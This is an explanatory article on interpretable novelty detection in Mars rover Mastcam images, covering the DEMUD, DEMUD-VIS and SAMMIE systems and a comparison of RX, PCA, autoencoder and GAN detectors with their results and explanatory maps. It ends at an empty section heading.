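# Kiri Wagstaff and collaborators on interpretable novelty detection in Mars rover images

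## Rover planning and the first explained detections, 2013–2019

Interpretable novelty detection for Mars rovers is research into programs that pick out unusual things in rover images and show scientists what is unusual about them. It grew out of a method that researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and their partners published in 2013, and most of it concerns Curiosity, the rover that landed in Gale crater in 2012. Kiri Wagstaff led the early work at JPL and also served as a tactical planner for the Opportunity rover. She now advises the Oregon State University Libraries on artificial intelligence and teaches a graduate course on machine learning. Hannah Kerner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on machine learning for planetary missions, is an assistant professor at Arizona State University and leads machine learning for two NASA agriculture programmes.

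### The planning problem

*Comparison of Novelty Detection Methods for Multispectral Images from the Mastcam Instrument* (Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2019) describes Mars rover operations as a loop. The rover makes observations and sends the data to Earth, where the science team studies the newest data and decides what the rover should observe on the next sol, or Martian day. Mission staff call this tactical planning. The Curiosity team typically has less than 12 hours for it after the data arrive, and the goal for Perseverance, the Mars 2020 rover, was five hours or less, according to *Novelty Detection for Multispectral Images with Application to Planetary Exploration* (Kerner, Wellington and colleagues, 2019). *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (Horton, Kerner and colleagues, 2021) points out that if someone notices a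 rock only afterwards, the rover may have to reverse course to visit it again.

The team relies, among other instruments, on Mastcam, a pair of colour cameras on Curiosity's mast, about two metres above the ground. Each camera has a wheel with eight filter positions. Besides allowing ordinary colour pictures, the wheel has six filters that each pass only a narrow band of light between about 400 and 1,100 nanometres, from the visible into the near infrared. Pictures of one scene through all six filters make a multispectral image, in which every pixel has a six-point spectrum. Analysts compare the bands to bring out differences among iron-bearing minerals that an ordinary colour picture can hide.

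The first versions of the images to reach Earth are uncalibrated thumbnails of around 140 by 100 pixels. Analysts' usual quick aids for spotting spectral differences, such as ratios between filters, need calibrated data, which often arrive too late for the day's planning. A program meant to influence the next sol's plan therefore has to work from small, raw images.

Novelty detection suits the task because no one can list in advance what a rover will find on Mars. Unlike a classifier, which learns named categories from labelled examples, a novelty detector learns only what ordinary data look like and scores each new item by how far it departs from them. Many detectors compute this score by using a model trained on ordinary items to reconstruct the new one. The difference between the item and its reconstruction, called the reconstruction error, is the measure of novelty.

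The Mastcam studies use ROC AUC to evaluate such scores. ROC AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random novel item above a random typical one. For example, two novel images and five typical ones make ten pairs of one novel and one typical image. If the novel image has the higher score in nine of them, the ROC AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### DEMUD and the residual

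A scientist who sees only a high score cannot tell what in the item produced it. In *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD*, Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues (2013) built a detector that explains its scores with numbers from the data. DEMUD stands for Discovery through Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data. A later project tried the method for ranking targets on board a rover.

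"Uninteresting" here means mainly what the scientist has already looked at. DEMUD keeps a model of the items it has selected so far. The model consists of their mean, μ, and a small number k of directions, the columns of a matrix U, along which those items vary most. A standard technique of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition (SVD), supplies the directions. In each round the program rebuilds every remaining item x from the model:

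x̂ = UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ

The length of the difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. DEMUD selects the item with the largest error and adds it to the model before the next round, so very similar items then rank lower. The first round uses a model of the whole data set because there are no earlier selections. The scientist does not need to label any items.

The explanation is the same residual, x − x̂, read feature by feature instead of as a single length. As an invented example with three wavelength bands, suppose the items selected so far have a mean of (2, 2, 2), and the model has a single direction, an equal change in brightness across all bands. A new item measures (5, 5, 8), which differs from the mean by (3, 3, 6). The closest match to this difference along the model's direction is its average, 4, in every band, so the reconstruction is (6, 6, 6) and the residual is (−1, −1, 2). The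 model accounts for the item's greater overall brightness but not for the high value in the third band relative to the other two, so the explanation identifies the third band as new.

Bands one and two are brighter than the mean. They have minus signs only because the bright third band raised the whole reconstruction. If the model has room for a second direction, it then reconstructs this item exactly, so an identical item would score zero in the next round.

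Wagstaff and colleagues tested DEMUD on a scene of Mars recorded by an orbiting spectrometer and divided into 26,500 segments with 230 wavelengths each. Eighteen segments contained magnesite, a carbonate that forms in the presence of water. DEMUD generally reached the first of these in five selections, compared with 1,472 for random selection and 7,227 for a ranking by distance from the mean. The residual for that segment was large at 2.3 and 2.5 micrometres, where magnesite has characteristic absorption bands, and small at 1.9 micrometres, where the model already included a band common to the whole scene. It was also large between 1.5 and 1.8 micrometres, but only because of the segment's overall brightness, so a geologist reading the plot still has to know which departures from the model carry information about minerals.

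The same researchers ran a small test with one intended user, a scientist from the team behind ChemCam, the Curiosity instrument that fires a laser at a rock and reads the spectrum of the light that comes back. The scientist sorted DEMUD's first 20 selections from a set of calibration-sample spectra measured on Earth into eight rock and mineral types, first without explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, compared with 13% for guessing. The entire gain came in the first ten selections, where the scientist got four right without explanations and nine with them. In the last ten, the scientist got one right both times.

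The gain is striking, but it comes from a single scientist, who saw the same spectra twice, always with the explanations second, and may have done better partly from practice. Besides showing residuals, the explanations named the chemical element responsible for the largest 5% of them, where known. A label showing more manganese than expected makes it much easier to identify rhodochrosite, which is manganese carbonate. Wagstaff and colleagues did not settle why the benefit faded. They suggested that the early samples may have been easier, that the early explanations may have shown larger differences, or that the scientist may have tired.

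### From residuals to pictures

Spectra are easier to work with than photographs because each number in the residual corresponds to a wavelength that a geologist can interpret. Wagstaff and Lee (2018), in *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets*, found that DEMUD works poorly on raw pixel values, because a small change in an object's position or in the light alters many pixels while the content of the scene stays the same. The residual was also hard to interpret, marking almost every pixel as novel in a photograph of a yellow flower.

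To fix this, they described each image by its content before looking for novelty. They passed the images through CaffeNet, a neural network trained on 1.2 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 everyday classes, and recorded the activations in one of its last three layers. Layers fc6 and fc7 each yield 4,096 numbers per image, and fc8 yields 1,000, one for each class. They then ran DEMUD on these lists of numbers exactly as they had run it on spectra.

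This improves the selections but makes the explanations unreadable, because each residual consists of 4,096 activations. Wagstaff and Lee therefore used an up-convolutional network, which generates a picture from activations, to draw two pictures for each selection. One, made from the reconstruction, shows the "expected" content, and the other, made from the residual, shows the "novel" content. Lee and Wagstaff developed the system further, under the name DEMUD-VIS, in *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (2019). In one example, the program selected a daisy from a collection of yellow things. The expected picture looked like a pile of lemons, while the novel one showed the flower's dark centre and the fine lines of its petals, with hardly any yellow.

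The second step was difficult because the network that generates the images had been trained on activations from real photographs, and a residual is not the activation pattern of any photograph. Some residuals produced blank or meaningless images. Lee and Wagstaff retrained the network to preserve negative values, which matter in a residual, and for fc6 they also shifted each residual's average to match that of the reconstruction. This produced usable images for fc6 but did not fully solve the problem for fc8.

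Lee and Wagstaff adopt a distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that fits the difference between their two systems. In an interpretable model, people can state the decision directly in terms they understand, as with the tests in a decision tree. An explainable model needs a separate account afterwards, in a language other than the model's own. DEMUD on spectra is interpretable, since the residual that explains a selection is the same quantity that produced the score. DEMUD-VIS needs an explanation after the fact, and a second neural network can add errors of its own to the picture. (SAMMIE, an autoencoder system for Mastcam images from 2019, avoids this detour with an error map that stays in pixels and wavelength bands.)

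The pictures could still be informative about Mars. Among Curiosity's images, DEMUD-VIS selected a view of the ultraviolet sensor on REMS, the rover's weather station, from sol 36, and later a view of the same sensor from sol 808. The expected picture for the later view showed a clean sensor, and the novel one highlighted its darker, dirtier appearance. Dust had settled on the sensor in the 772 sols between the two images. The program had no information about dates and selected the two views as extremes.

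### How well it found new things

The Curiosity collection held 6,712 images from several of the rover's instruments. People had sorted them into 25 classes, which the program could not see. To score a method, Lee and Wagstaff counted the classes found after each of its first 300 selections, added the counts, and expressed the sum as a percentage of the total for a perfect run, in which each of the first 25 selections reveals a new class. DEMUD scored 93.75% with layer fc8 and 91.51% with fc6, while random selection scored 75.97%. Over the 300 selections, DEMUD with fc8 averaged 1.5 classes behind a perfect run, and random selection averaged almost six behind. Only DEMUD with network features found all 25 classes.

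| Features | DEMUD, 2018 | SVD, 2018 | DEMUD, 2019 | SVD, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc8 | 91.14 | 70.28 | 93.75 | 47.17 |
| fc7 | 92.75 | 74.60 | 92.56 | 36.19 |
| fc6 | 89.56 | 76.03 | 91.51 | 39.54 |
| Raw pixels | 69.17 | 55.36 | 69.32 | 47.64 |

That is a good result for a network that had not been trained on Mars images and labeled the rover's wheels as waffle irons. But the test involves little geology. Many of the classes are rover parts, such as the wheels, drill and calibration targets, while the Martian surface is divided into broad classes such as "ground" and "horizon". The last ten images in DEMUD's ranking were all "ground". A method can score very well without being able to tell one rock from another, the ability a planning team would mostly want.

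The SVD columns show a simpler alternative to DEMUD. It fits one model to the whole data set and ranks every image by reconstruction error, without updating as it goes. In 2019 it did far worse than chance, probably because Lee and Wagstaff kept the largest possible number of components, which is the smaller of the number of features and the number of images. For fc6 that means 4,096 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Multiplying by UUᵀ then changes nothing, so x̂ equals x, the true reconstruction error of every image is zero, and the ranking depends only on the computer's rounding error. DEMUD used the same setting but avoided this problem because its model contains only the images selected so far, and 300 images cannot span 4,096 dimensions.

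Earlier results also suggest that the SVD does worse with more components. In 2018, with 50 components, it scored between 70 and 76 with network features, close to the random score of 76.33. Some other settings changed between the two papers, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of components alone. But in the 2013 magnesite test, the one-off SVD found the mineral after two selections with two components and after 209 with eight. DEMUD still has an advantage, since it also beat random selection and the 50-component SVD by a wide margin, but the gap of about 50 points in 2019 is not a reliable measure of that advantage.

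In 2018 Wagstaff and Lee wrote that a system for finding novel images could explain its choices without giving up performance. Their results a year later were more mixed. Layer fc8 gave the best discovery scores on every data set, but its pictures were deformed and blurred, so Lee and Wagstaff drew their remaining examples from fc6, which gave the clearest ones. Switching to fc6 lowered the score by about two points on the Curiosity images. On photographs of stonefly larvae, whose classes even trained people find hard to tell apart, it lowered the score by nearly 28 points, from 95.37 to 67.59. Selecting images with fc8 and explaining them with fc6 would not solve the problem, because the explanations would come from a different model than the one that made the selections.

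### The user study

Lee and Wagstaff used an online survey to test whether the explanatory pictures help people. They used 445 photographs from ten classes of mostly yellow things, such as bananas, lemons, daisies, school buses and spaghetti squash, so that colour alone would not reveal what was new. Participants saw the first 20 images that DEMUD-VIS selected from this set, in order, and for each one answered whether it contained something new, given the images they had already seen. The choices were "yes" (a new type of object), "some" (a new aspect of a known type), "minor" (only unimportant details), "no" (a duplicate) and "not sure". Lee and Wagstaff randomly assigned participants to see either the image alone or the image with the two explanatory pictures, labelled "known content" and "new content".

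Over two months, 399 people responded to the survey and 280 finished it. Of those who saw only the images, 80% finished, compared with 61% of those who also saw explanations. That left about 159 people in the first group and 121 in the second, and those who finished with explanations tended to have more education. The groups had been randomly assigned, but the uneven dropout made them less comparable. Lee and Wagstaff took the dropout difference as a sign that the explanations demanded more effort or persistence. The average time was 366 seconds without explanations and 457 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

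The researchers had predicted that explanations would make people more confident, and so less likely to answer "not sure". Instead, people with explanations gave that answer more often (30 times in 2,420) than people without them (9 times in 3,180). The difference was significant, although the answer was rare in both groups.

Lee and Wagstaff had also predicted more "yes" answers from the group with explanations. There was no significant difference overall, but the groups differed on six of the 20 images. People with explanations more often answered "yes" to three of them: an ear of corn shown with a green can, a daisy with a yellow centre, and a picture of very green bananas dominated by the stem. Lee and Wagstaff see this as a benefit of the explanations, because it suggests greater sensitivity to novelty within a class. But "yes" meant a new type of object, and corn, daisies and bananas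 had all appeared before, so the appropriate answer was "some". The other three images did show new types of object, and people with explanations were less likely to answer "yes" to them. Judged by the class labels, the group without explanations did better on all six.

Lee and Wagstaff suspect a learning curve and recommend more training for future users. The three new types of object came at selections 2, 3 and 5, when people may not yet have known how to read the pictures, and the other three came at selections 14, 16 and 17. Because everyone saw the images in this same order, the study cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of the kind of novelty.

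Lee and Wagstaff aimed the survey at the general public but also advertised it at JPL, so people who work on Mars missions may have answered it. But none of the 20 images came from Mars, and respondents were not planning for a rover.

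## SAMMIE, an autoencoder system for Mastcam images, 2019

In 2019 Kerner, Wagstaff and several Mastcam scientists used residuals to look for novelty in the raw thumbnails that reach Curiosity's planners first. They called their system SAMMIE, for Selections based on Autoencoder Modeling of Multispectral Image Expectations. One neural network reconstructs a piece of an image, a second uses the errors to label the piece novel or typical, and plots show an analyst where and at which wavelengths the errors occur.

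### The autoencoder and its error map

The first network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. It works on crops of 64 × 64 pixels in six bands, or 24,576 numbers. Three layers of small filters reduce each crop to a block of 16 × 16 × 3, or 768 numbers, and three matching layers expand it back to full size. Compressing the data by a factor of 32 leaves room only for patterns that recur in the training images. If those images show ordinary Martian ground, the network should rebuild sand and bedrock well and an unfamiliar rock badly. Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal later confirmed the need for tight compression in *Novelty detection in rover-based planetary surface images using autoencoders* (2022). They found that networks that lose little information can reproduce new images in too much detail, which makes them poor novelty detectors.

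During training, the network adjusts its filters to reduce the mean squared error between a crop X and its reconstruction X̂:

E(X, X̂) = (1 / NMK) Σᵢⱼₖ (xᵢⱼₖ − x̂ᵢⱼₖ)²

Here xᵢⱼₖ is the brightness at row i, column j and band k. N and M are both 64, and K is 6. The error map consists of the same squared differences before averaging:

δᵢⱼₖ = (xᵢⱼₖ − x̂ᵢⱼₖ)²

The map has the same shape as the crop, so each error corresponds to a known pixel and band. But the errors are squared, so unlike DEMUD's residuals they have no sign, and the map alone cannot show whether a rock is brighter or darker than expected.

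Kerner and colleagues took their data from 739 six-band thumbnails, which Mastcam's two cameras recorded between sols 3 and 1666. An expert on the Mastcam team picked out the novel features, which gave 332 boxed crops. These included natural features, such as an iron meteorite and an outcrop that may contain the iron sulfate jarosite, and marks left by the rover, such as a drill hole with its tailings and ground that the wheels had broken and scuffed. For typical data, the team cut 98,800 crops at random from the remaining imagery.

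### Why one error score was not enough

Earlier autoencoder systems flagged an image when its overall error, E, passed a threshold. That worked poorly here because the errors of typical and novel crops overlapped heavily. One reason is that novel features vary greatly in size, and averaging dilutes the small ones. For example, suppose a rock of 9 by 9 pixels has a squared error of 25, while the ground around it has an error of 0.5. The rock fills 2% of the crop, so the average error is about 0.98. A crop of rough but ordinary ground with an error of 1 everywhere would score slightly higher.

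The error maps of these two crops look nothing alike, and SAMMIE's second network can use that difference because it receives the whole map. This small convolutional network, a type that detects local patterns in an image, outputs the probability that the crop is novel and the probability that it is typical. The team trained it on the maps of 98,700 typical and 300 novel crops. They weighted each novel crop 329 times as heavily as a typical one because otherwise the network could have done well by classifying nearly every crop as typical.

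### The test on 132 crops

The remaining 100 typical and 32 novel crops formed the test set. Kerner and colleagues compared SAMMIE with classifiers that received only the average error and with others that received the image itself. They also tried Inception-V3, a large network trained on everyday photographs. It accepts only three channels, so they trained separate versions for the three shorter and three longer wavelengths.

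| Input | Classifier | Novel found (of 32) | False alarms (of 100) | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Naive Bayes | 9 | 6 | 78.0% | 0.62 |
| Average error | Small neural network | 9 | 6 | 78.0% | 0.73 |
| Error map, longer bands | Inception-V3 | 8 | 3 | 79.5% | 0.79 |
| Error map, shorter bands | Inception-V3 | 28 | 16 | 84.8% | 0.90 |
| Error map, all bands | SAMMIE | 28 | 1 | 96.2% | 0.98 |
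| Image, all bands | Convolutional network | 13 | 4 | 82.6% | 0.87 |
| Image, longer bands | Inception-V3 | 16 | 1 | 87.1% | 0.91 |
| Image, shorter bands | Inception-V3 | 21 | 2 | 90.1% | 0.95 |

Labeling every crop typical would score 75.8%. Compared with that baseline, the average error gave only three more correct answers out of 132, while SAMMIE gave 27 more. With all six bands, a convolutional network detected 28 novel crops from the error map and 13 from the image itself, which suggests that the autoencoder is useful. Both versions of Inception-V3 did better on the images than on the error maps. Kerner and colleagues think this is because error maps look less like the photographs on which Inception-V3 was originally trained.

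The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the team chose each classifier's threshold to maximize accuracy on the test set itself. A working system would have to fix its threshold beforehand. SAMMIE also leads on ROC AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, but only by a small margin, with 0.98 against 0.95 for the best direct classifier.

A second problem is overlap between the training and test data. The counts imply that the 100 typical test crops were among the 98,800 used to train the autoencoder. Each source image also yielded more than 130 typical crops on average, far more than a thumbnail can hold without overlap, so many test crops must show ground that also appears in the second network's training crops. Novel crops from the same scene could likewise be in both the training and test sets. In their comparison of methods later that year, Kerner and colleagues divided the typical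 images into training and test sets before cropping them. SAMMIE could be retested in the same way, because the file names in the released data, *Mars novelty detection Mastcam labeled dataset* (2018), give the image sequence, camera and sol of each crop.

About a quarter of the test crops were novel, compared with only 300 of the 99,000 crops in the second network's training data. At the test rates, SAMMIE would flag about 262 of those 300 novel crops and 987 typical ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 typical crops. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or between roughly 25 and 5,400 false alarms. The 300-in-99,000 ratio also depends on how many typical crops the team chose to cut. In the data for the later comparison, 156 of 477 whole images contained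 something novel, so a planner would see novelty more often than the crop counts suggest. But each image contains many possible crops, and each is another chance for a false alarm.

SAMMIE correctly classified every crop for which its confidence was at least 99.9%, though these were the easier cases. More than half of the typical crops in this group contained rover hardware, such as the calibration target that Mastcam often photographs. The novel ones included two meteorites and several marks from brushing or drilling.

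### Observed and expected spectra

In its explanations, SAMMIE first marks in red the pixels with the largest errors. For any pixel, it can then plot the observed spectrum and the autoencoder's reconstruction across the six bands, so the analyst can see both the direction and the size of the difference.

This suits Mastcam analysts, who usually select a region, plot its spectrum and compare it with the known patterns of different materials. *Vis/NIR Spectral Differences of Materials Within Gale Crater, Mars* (Wellington, Bell and colleagues, 2017) describes shortcuts they also use. At Marias Pass, for instance, the slope of the spectrum between 751 and 867 nanometres was enough to distinguish a few small slabs, probably containing an iron sulfate, from the rock around them. Such shortcuts work only for features that someone has thought to look for. With SAMMIE, the comparison is with patterns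 the autoencoder has learned, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a feature first.

Kerner and colleagues give two examples from the same image. The first is a rock they describe as an iron meteorite, which is brighter than expected at 1,013 nanometres. They connect this with the rise in reflectance between 937 and 1,013 nanometres that is typical of iron meteorites compared with Martian materials. In the second example, a region SAMMIE classified as typical, the observed and expected spectra match well.

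It is unclear what this rock is. The image credit gives sol 346 and a sequence number listed as La Reine in *Compositional and Mineralogic Interpretation of MSL Curiosity Rover Mastcam Multispectral Measurements*, by Wellington, Bell and colleagues. They describe La Reine as a loose rock with strong near-infrared absorption, possibly rich in the mineral orthopyroxene. Curiosity did not see its first iron meteorites until sol 634, according to *First Iron Meteorites Observed By the Mars Science Laboratory (MSL) Rover Curiosity*. The credit may name the wrong image. If it is correct, the plot could fit either an iron meteorite or a rock like La Reine, because a rock that absorbs light at slightly shorter wavelengths can also brighten again towards 1,013 nanometres. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to check whether the whole observed curve rises steadily, as it does for an iron meteorite,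 or dips first, as it does for a rock like La Reine.

The second example is a raised ridge that the rover's wheel crushed. From about 750 nanometres upwards, its signal relative to the green band at 527 nanometres is much lower than in the autoencoder's reconstruction. Kerner and colleagues note that other instruments on Curiosity had measured a similar near-infrared decrease in magnesium-rich ridges. The crushing may account for part of the difference, because the wheel exposed greyer rock beneath the reddish dust that covers most undisturbed ground. On their poster, Wellington and colleagues describe the broken ridges as spectrally similar to drill powder and other grey rocks nearby.

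The plots are therefore more useful for directing attention than for identifying minerals. Wellington, Bell and colleagues note in *Visible to near-infrared MSL/Mastcam multispectral imaging* that even a full 12-point spectrum from both cameras is generally not enough to identify a mineral without other evidence. SAMMIE's plots have six points and use uncalibrated data, so an analyst cannot match them directly to reference spectra.

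The plots also explain only part of SAMMIE's decision. The red pixels show where the autoencoder failed, but the second network decides whether the failure counts as novelty. Kerner and colleagues consider this an advantage because the second network can learn to ignore errors from overexposed or saturated pixels. As a result, two crops with equally strong red patches can receive opposite labels, and the plots don't show why.

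Kerner and colleagues did not measure whether the plots helped any scientist notice, understand or choose a target, and left experiments on whether the system benefits mission operations for future work. Wagstaff, Bell and colleagues (2019) report in *Enhancing JPL's Mission Science Planning & Data Discovery Capabilities with Machine Learning* that two analysts who labelled images also gave feedback on the system's design and output. Such feedback can improve a display, but it does not show how much the display adds to what analysts can already do. It may add little for meteorites. Wellington, Johnson and colleagues (2018) report in *Iron Meteorite Candidates Within Gale Crater, Mars, from MSL/Mastcam Multispectral Observations* that likely iron meteorites are often easy to notice after standard image enhancement. A useful experiment would test whether SAMMIE leads analysts to such rocks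 sooner, while there is still time to change the plan.

### The need for labelled novelties

SAMMIE's autoencoder learns from typical images alone, but its second network also needs labelled examples of novelty. Wagstaff and colleagues soon raised a more basic objection to this design, which was that it may be impossible to supply examples of every kind of novelty in advance, and that a system trained this way may find only the kinds in its training examples. Horton and colleagues defined a novelty detector in 2021 as a system that models typical examples instead of sorting typical from novel. SAMMIE's second network is an ordinary classifier by that definition.

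Kerner and colleagues had made a similar criticism of the best direct classifier, which they did not expect to do well on features missing from its training set. SAMMIE may be less prone to this problem because the autoencoder removes much of the familiar content before the second network runs, and a compact patch of error might look much the same whether a meteorite or an unknown mineral caused it. The 2019 test could not show whether this happens, because the team drew its 32 novel test crops at random from the same 332 crops as the training examples. A stricter test would withhold one kind of novelty, such as meteorites, from training and check whether SAMMIE could still find it.

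The team turned instead to methods that learn only from typical images. Researchers still use a later version of the Mastcam data as a benchmark, and *VAD4Space* (2026) also trains its models only on typical geology.

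## Four methods and their explanatory pictures compared, 2019–2022

After SAMMIE, Kerner and colleagues compared four kinds of detector, all of which learn only from typical images. They gave first results in a short 2019 abstract and the full comparison in *Comparison of novelty detection methods for multispectral images in rover-based planetary exploration* (2020).

### How the four methods score novelty

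The Reed-Xiaoli detector, or RX, scores one pixel at a time. It needs only two things from the typical training images: the mean spectrum, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each band varies and how the bands vary together. A pixel with spectrum x scores

RX(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pixel lies from the mean relative to how much the background usually varies in that direction. Suppose two bands each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The bands usually brighten and darken together, so the background has a variance of 0.019 in overall brightness but only 0.001 in colour, where one band rises as the other falls. A brighter pixel at (0.7, 0.7) has a squared distance of 0.08 from the mean, all of it in brightness, and scores 0.08 / 0.019, or 4.2.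 An oddly coloured pixel at (0.6, 0.4) has a squared distance of only 0.02, but all of it is in colour, so it scores 0.02 / 0.001, or 20.

RX usually uses the rest of the same image as its background. Kerner and colleagues instead used the whole training set of typical images, so unusual ground that fills an entire image can still stand out.

The other three methods compress a crop and rebuild it. Principal component analysis (PCA) works like the one-off SVD that Lee and Wagstaff had compared with DEMUD, except that it fits its model only to typical crops. In 2019 the team kept the first 100 components and again called the method SVD. A crop scores high if no combination of those 100 components closely matches it.

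The autoencoder had the same architecture as SAMMIE's. Training SAMMIE on mean squared error had produced noisy reconstructions, which raised the error on ordinary ground and caused false alarms. Kerner and colleagues therefore added a second training goal, structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small windows of the original and the reconstruction:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s₁₂ + c₂) / [(m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(s₁² + s₂² + c₂)]

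Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, s₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable. Identical windows score 1. If the autoencoder blurs a patch of faint pebbles into flat grey, the squared error may be tiny, but s₂ and s₁₂ fall to zero, which lowers SSIM. The 2020 paper compares autoencoders trained on squared error, on SSIM and on both.

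A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Kerner and colleagues used a version with a third network, an encoder, which turns a real crop into a list of numbers from which the generator can rebuild the crop. The novelty score is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and the discriminator's loss on the crop.

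### The first results, 2019

The data came from 477 six-band thumbnails taken by Mastcam's right camera, which had recorded more multispectral images than the left. The test set in the 2019 abstract held 237 novel crops and 1,302 typical ones. The team sorted the novel crops into eight kinds. Four resulted from the rover's activity: drill holes, spots brushed clean by its dust removal tool, dump piles of discarded sample material, and broken rock. The other four are natural: meteorites, veins, bedrock, and float rocks, loose rocks that have moved from where they formed.

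Besides ROC AUC, Kerner and colleagues reported precision at N, the share of the N highest-scoring crops that are novel. This measure suits a planner who has time to check only a few suggestions. Picking crops at random would give a precision of about 15%.

| Method | Top 15 | Top 50 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 87% | 52% | 32% |
| SVD | 60% | 38% | 36% |
| RX | 27% | 14% | 11% |
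| GAN | 20% | 38% | 33% |

The autoencoder's large lead over SVD at the top of the list was a difference of only four novel crops (13 to 9), and by the top 200 SVD was slightly ahead. The GAN found only three novel crops in its first 15 selections, then 16 in the next 35. RX did worse than random selection over the top 200.

Kerner and colleagues inspected RX's false alarms and concluded that it was reacting to abrupt colour changes left by JPEG compression in the thumbnails. The formula helps explain this. In the two-band example, it gives a shift in colour 19 times the weight of an equal shift in brightness, whether the colour comes from a mineral or from compression.

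### A different ranking in 2020

In the 2020 results, the best method depended on the type of novelty. Pixel-wise RX and the autoencoders trained with SSIM did best on drill holes, brushed spots and dump piles. PCA, the GAN and the autoencoder trained on squared error did best on bedrock, veins, float rocks and broken rock. This ranking comes from draft pages of the paper on a JPL poster by Wagstaff, Bell and colleagues (2019), *Enhancing JPL’s Mission Science Planning & Data Discovery Capabilities with Machine Learning*. In the draft, RX and the SSIM-trained autoencoders scored near or below chance on the second group. Meteorites fit neither group, since pixel-wise RX did best on them but the SSIM-trained autoencoders were among the worst.

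In 2019, the GAN performed best on drill holes, brushed spots and dump piles, SVD performed best on meteorites, and RX ranked last overall. Stefanuk and Skonieczny (2022) report that in the 2020 paper RX had an overall ROC AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the best autoencoder.

The cause of the reversal is unclear because several things changed at once. The later test set had 430 novel and 426 typical crops, and the team also tried several ways of turning reconstruction errors into a score. The scoring may matter a good deal. In 2019, an autoencoder trained on both goals performed nearly as well as SVD on bedrock, broken rock, float rocks and meteorites, but its 2020 counterpart did poorly on all four.

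The mix of features also affects the overall scores. Because ROC AUC compares every novel crop with the same typical crops, a method's overall score is the average of its scores on the eight kinds of feature, weighted by the number of crops of each kind. A method that does well on the most common kinds will score well overall even if it fails on several others.

The weights are very uneven. In *Don't Blindly Trust Your CNN*, Howard, Barrett and Kunze list the data by kind for an Oxford project on object detection. Their counts add up to 435 novel crops, five more than the test set in the 2020 comparison. Meteorites make up 8%, while drill holes, brushed spots and dump piles together make up 61%, assuming their "dirt" category means brushed spots. Because RX did poorly on most of the other kinds, it would have to average about 0.83 or more across those three to reach 0.72 overall with these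 weights.

If broken rock is included, 79% of the novel crops show something the rover did. These marks can be scientifically useful because drilling and crushing expose fresh material, but the planners ordered the drilling and brushing, so they already know where to look. For a team hoping to find a rock that nobody has noticed, the results on the 21% of crops showing natural features matter more than the overall score.

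### Shape or colour?

Kerner and colleagues (2020) call the features that RX and the SSIM-trained autoencoders detect best "morphological" novelties, meaning that their shape is unusual, and contrast them with "spectral" ones. This description is puzzling for RX, because pixel-wise RX doesn't use information about shape. Shuffling all the pixels in a crop would destroy the round outline of a drill hole but leave every pixel's score unchanged.

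RX probably detects these features because they differ in colour and brightness as well as in shape. A drill hole is dark and often has a ring of grey powder around it, a brushed spot has lost its reddish dust, and a dump pile consists of processed material. People recognise these features by shape, but RX can find them from their spectra alone. An autoencoder trained with SSIM may respond to the shapes, because SSIM depends on how brightness is arranged within a window. The two methods could therefore succeed on the same crops for different reasons, and running both on shuffled crops would help test this.

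The "spectral" label is also a poor guide to RX's performance. The poster classes both meteorites and veins as spectral novelties, yet Stefanuk and Skonieczny quote an ROC AUC of 0.97 for RX on meteorites and 0.22 on veins. An AUC of 0.22 means that RX scores a randomly chosen typical crop above a randomly chosen vein crop 78% of the time. This may be because a thin vein changes few pixels, while many typical crops contain shadows or rover parts with more extreme spectra.

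### Six pictures of one meteorite

Kerner and colleagues also compared the methods' explanations. The autoencoders, the GAN and PCA each produce an error map like SAMMIE's, with a squared error for every pixel and band. RX gives one score per pixel, so its map shows where a crop is unusual but not at which wavelengths. An analyst would have to plot the pixel's spectrum against the background mean to identify them.

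The draft pages on Wagstaff and colleagues' poster show these maps for a crop containing part of a nickel-iron meteorite. All three autoencoders gave similar maps, with most of the high-error pixels on the meteorite. The poster describes the other methods' maps as "less obvious". The 2020 abstract concludes that autoencoders' explanations are the most useful for helping users understand and trust detections, and that existing GAN methods may be limited in this respect.

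Differences in training and scoring give good reason to expect the GAN to do worse. An autoencoder trained on squared error learns to match each pixel of its input. The GAN's generator learns to produce realistic images, so its reconstruction can look like Martian ground without matching the crop, and errors then appear all over the error map. The map also omits the part of the GAN's score that comes from the discriminator.

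But the claim about users rests on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures. Neither the abstract nor the draft's discussion of the meteorite describes a test in which planners used the maps, and in 2021 Horton and colleagues called the comparison a "qualitative evaluation". The researchers knew what they were looking for when they judged the maps, so a map that seemed obvious to them might mislead a planner seeing the crop for the first time.

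The meteorite is also a weak example for the claim, because two of the three autoencoders that marked it clearly were among the worst methods at detecting meteorites, while RX, whose map was less clear, was the best. A clear map helps little if the detector ranks the crop too low for anyone to open it. Horton and colleagues later chose RX for a tool meant for planners.

Researchers could first check the maps without involving users. The released data include only a label for each whole crop, so experts would need to outline the novel feature within each test crop. Researchers could then measure how much of each map's error falls inside the outline. This would show whether the maps highlight the right place, but not whether they change anyone's decision.

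### Later detectors on the same data

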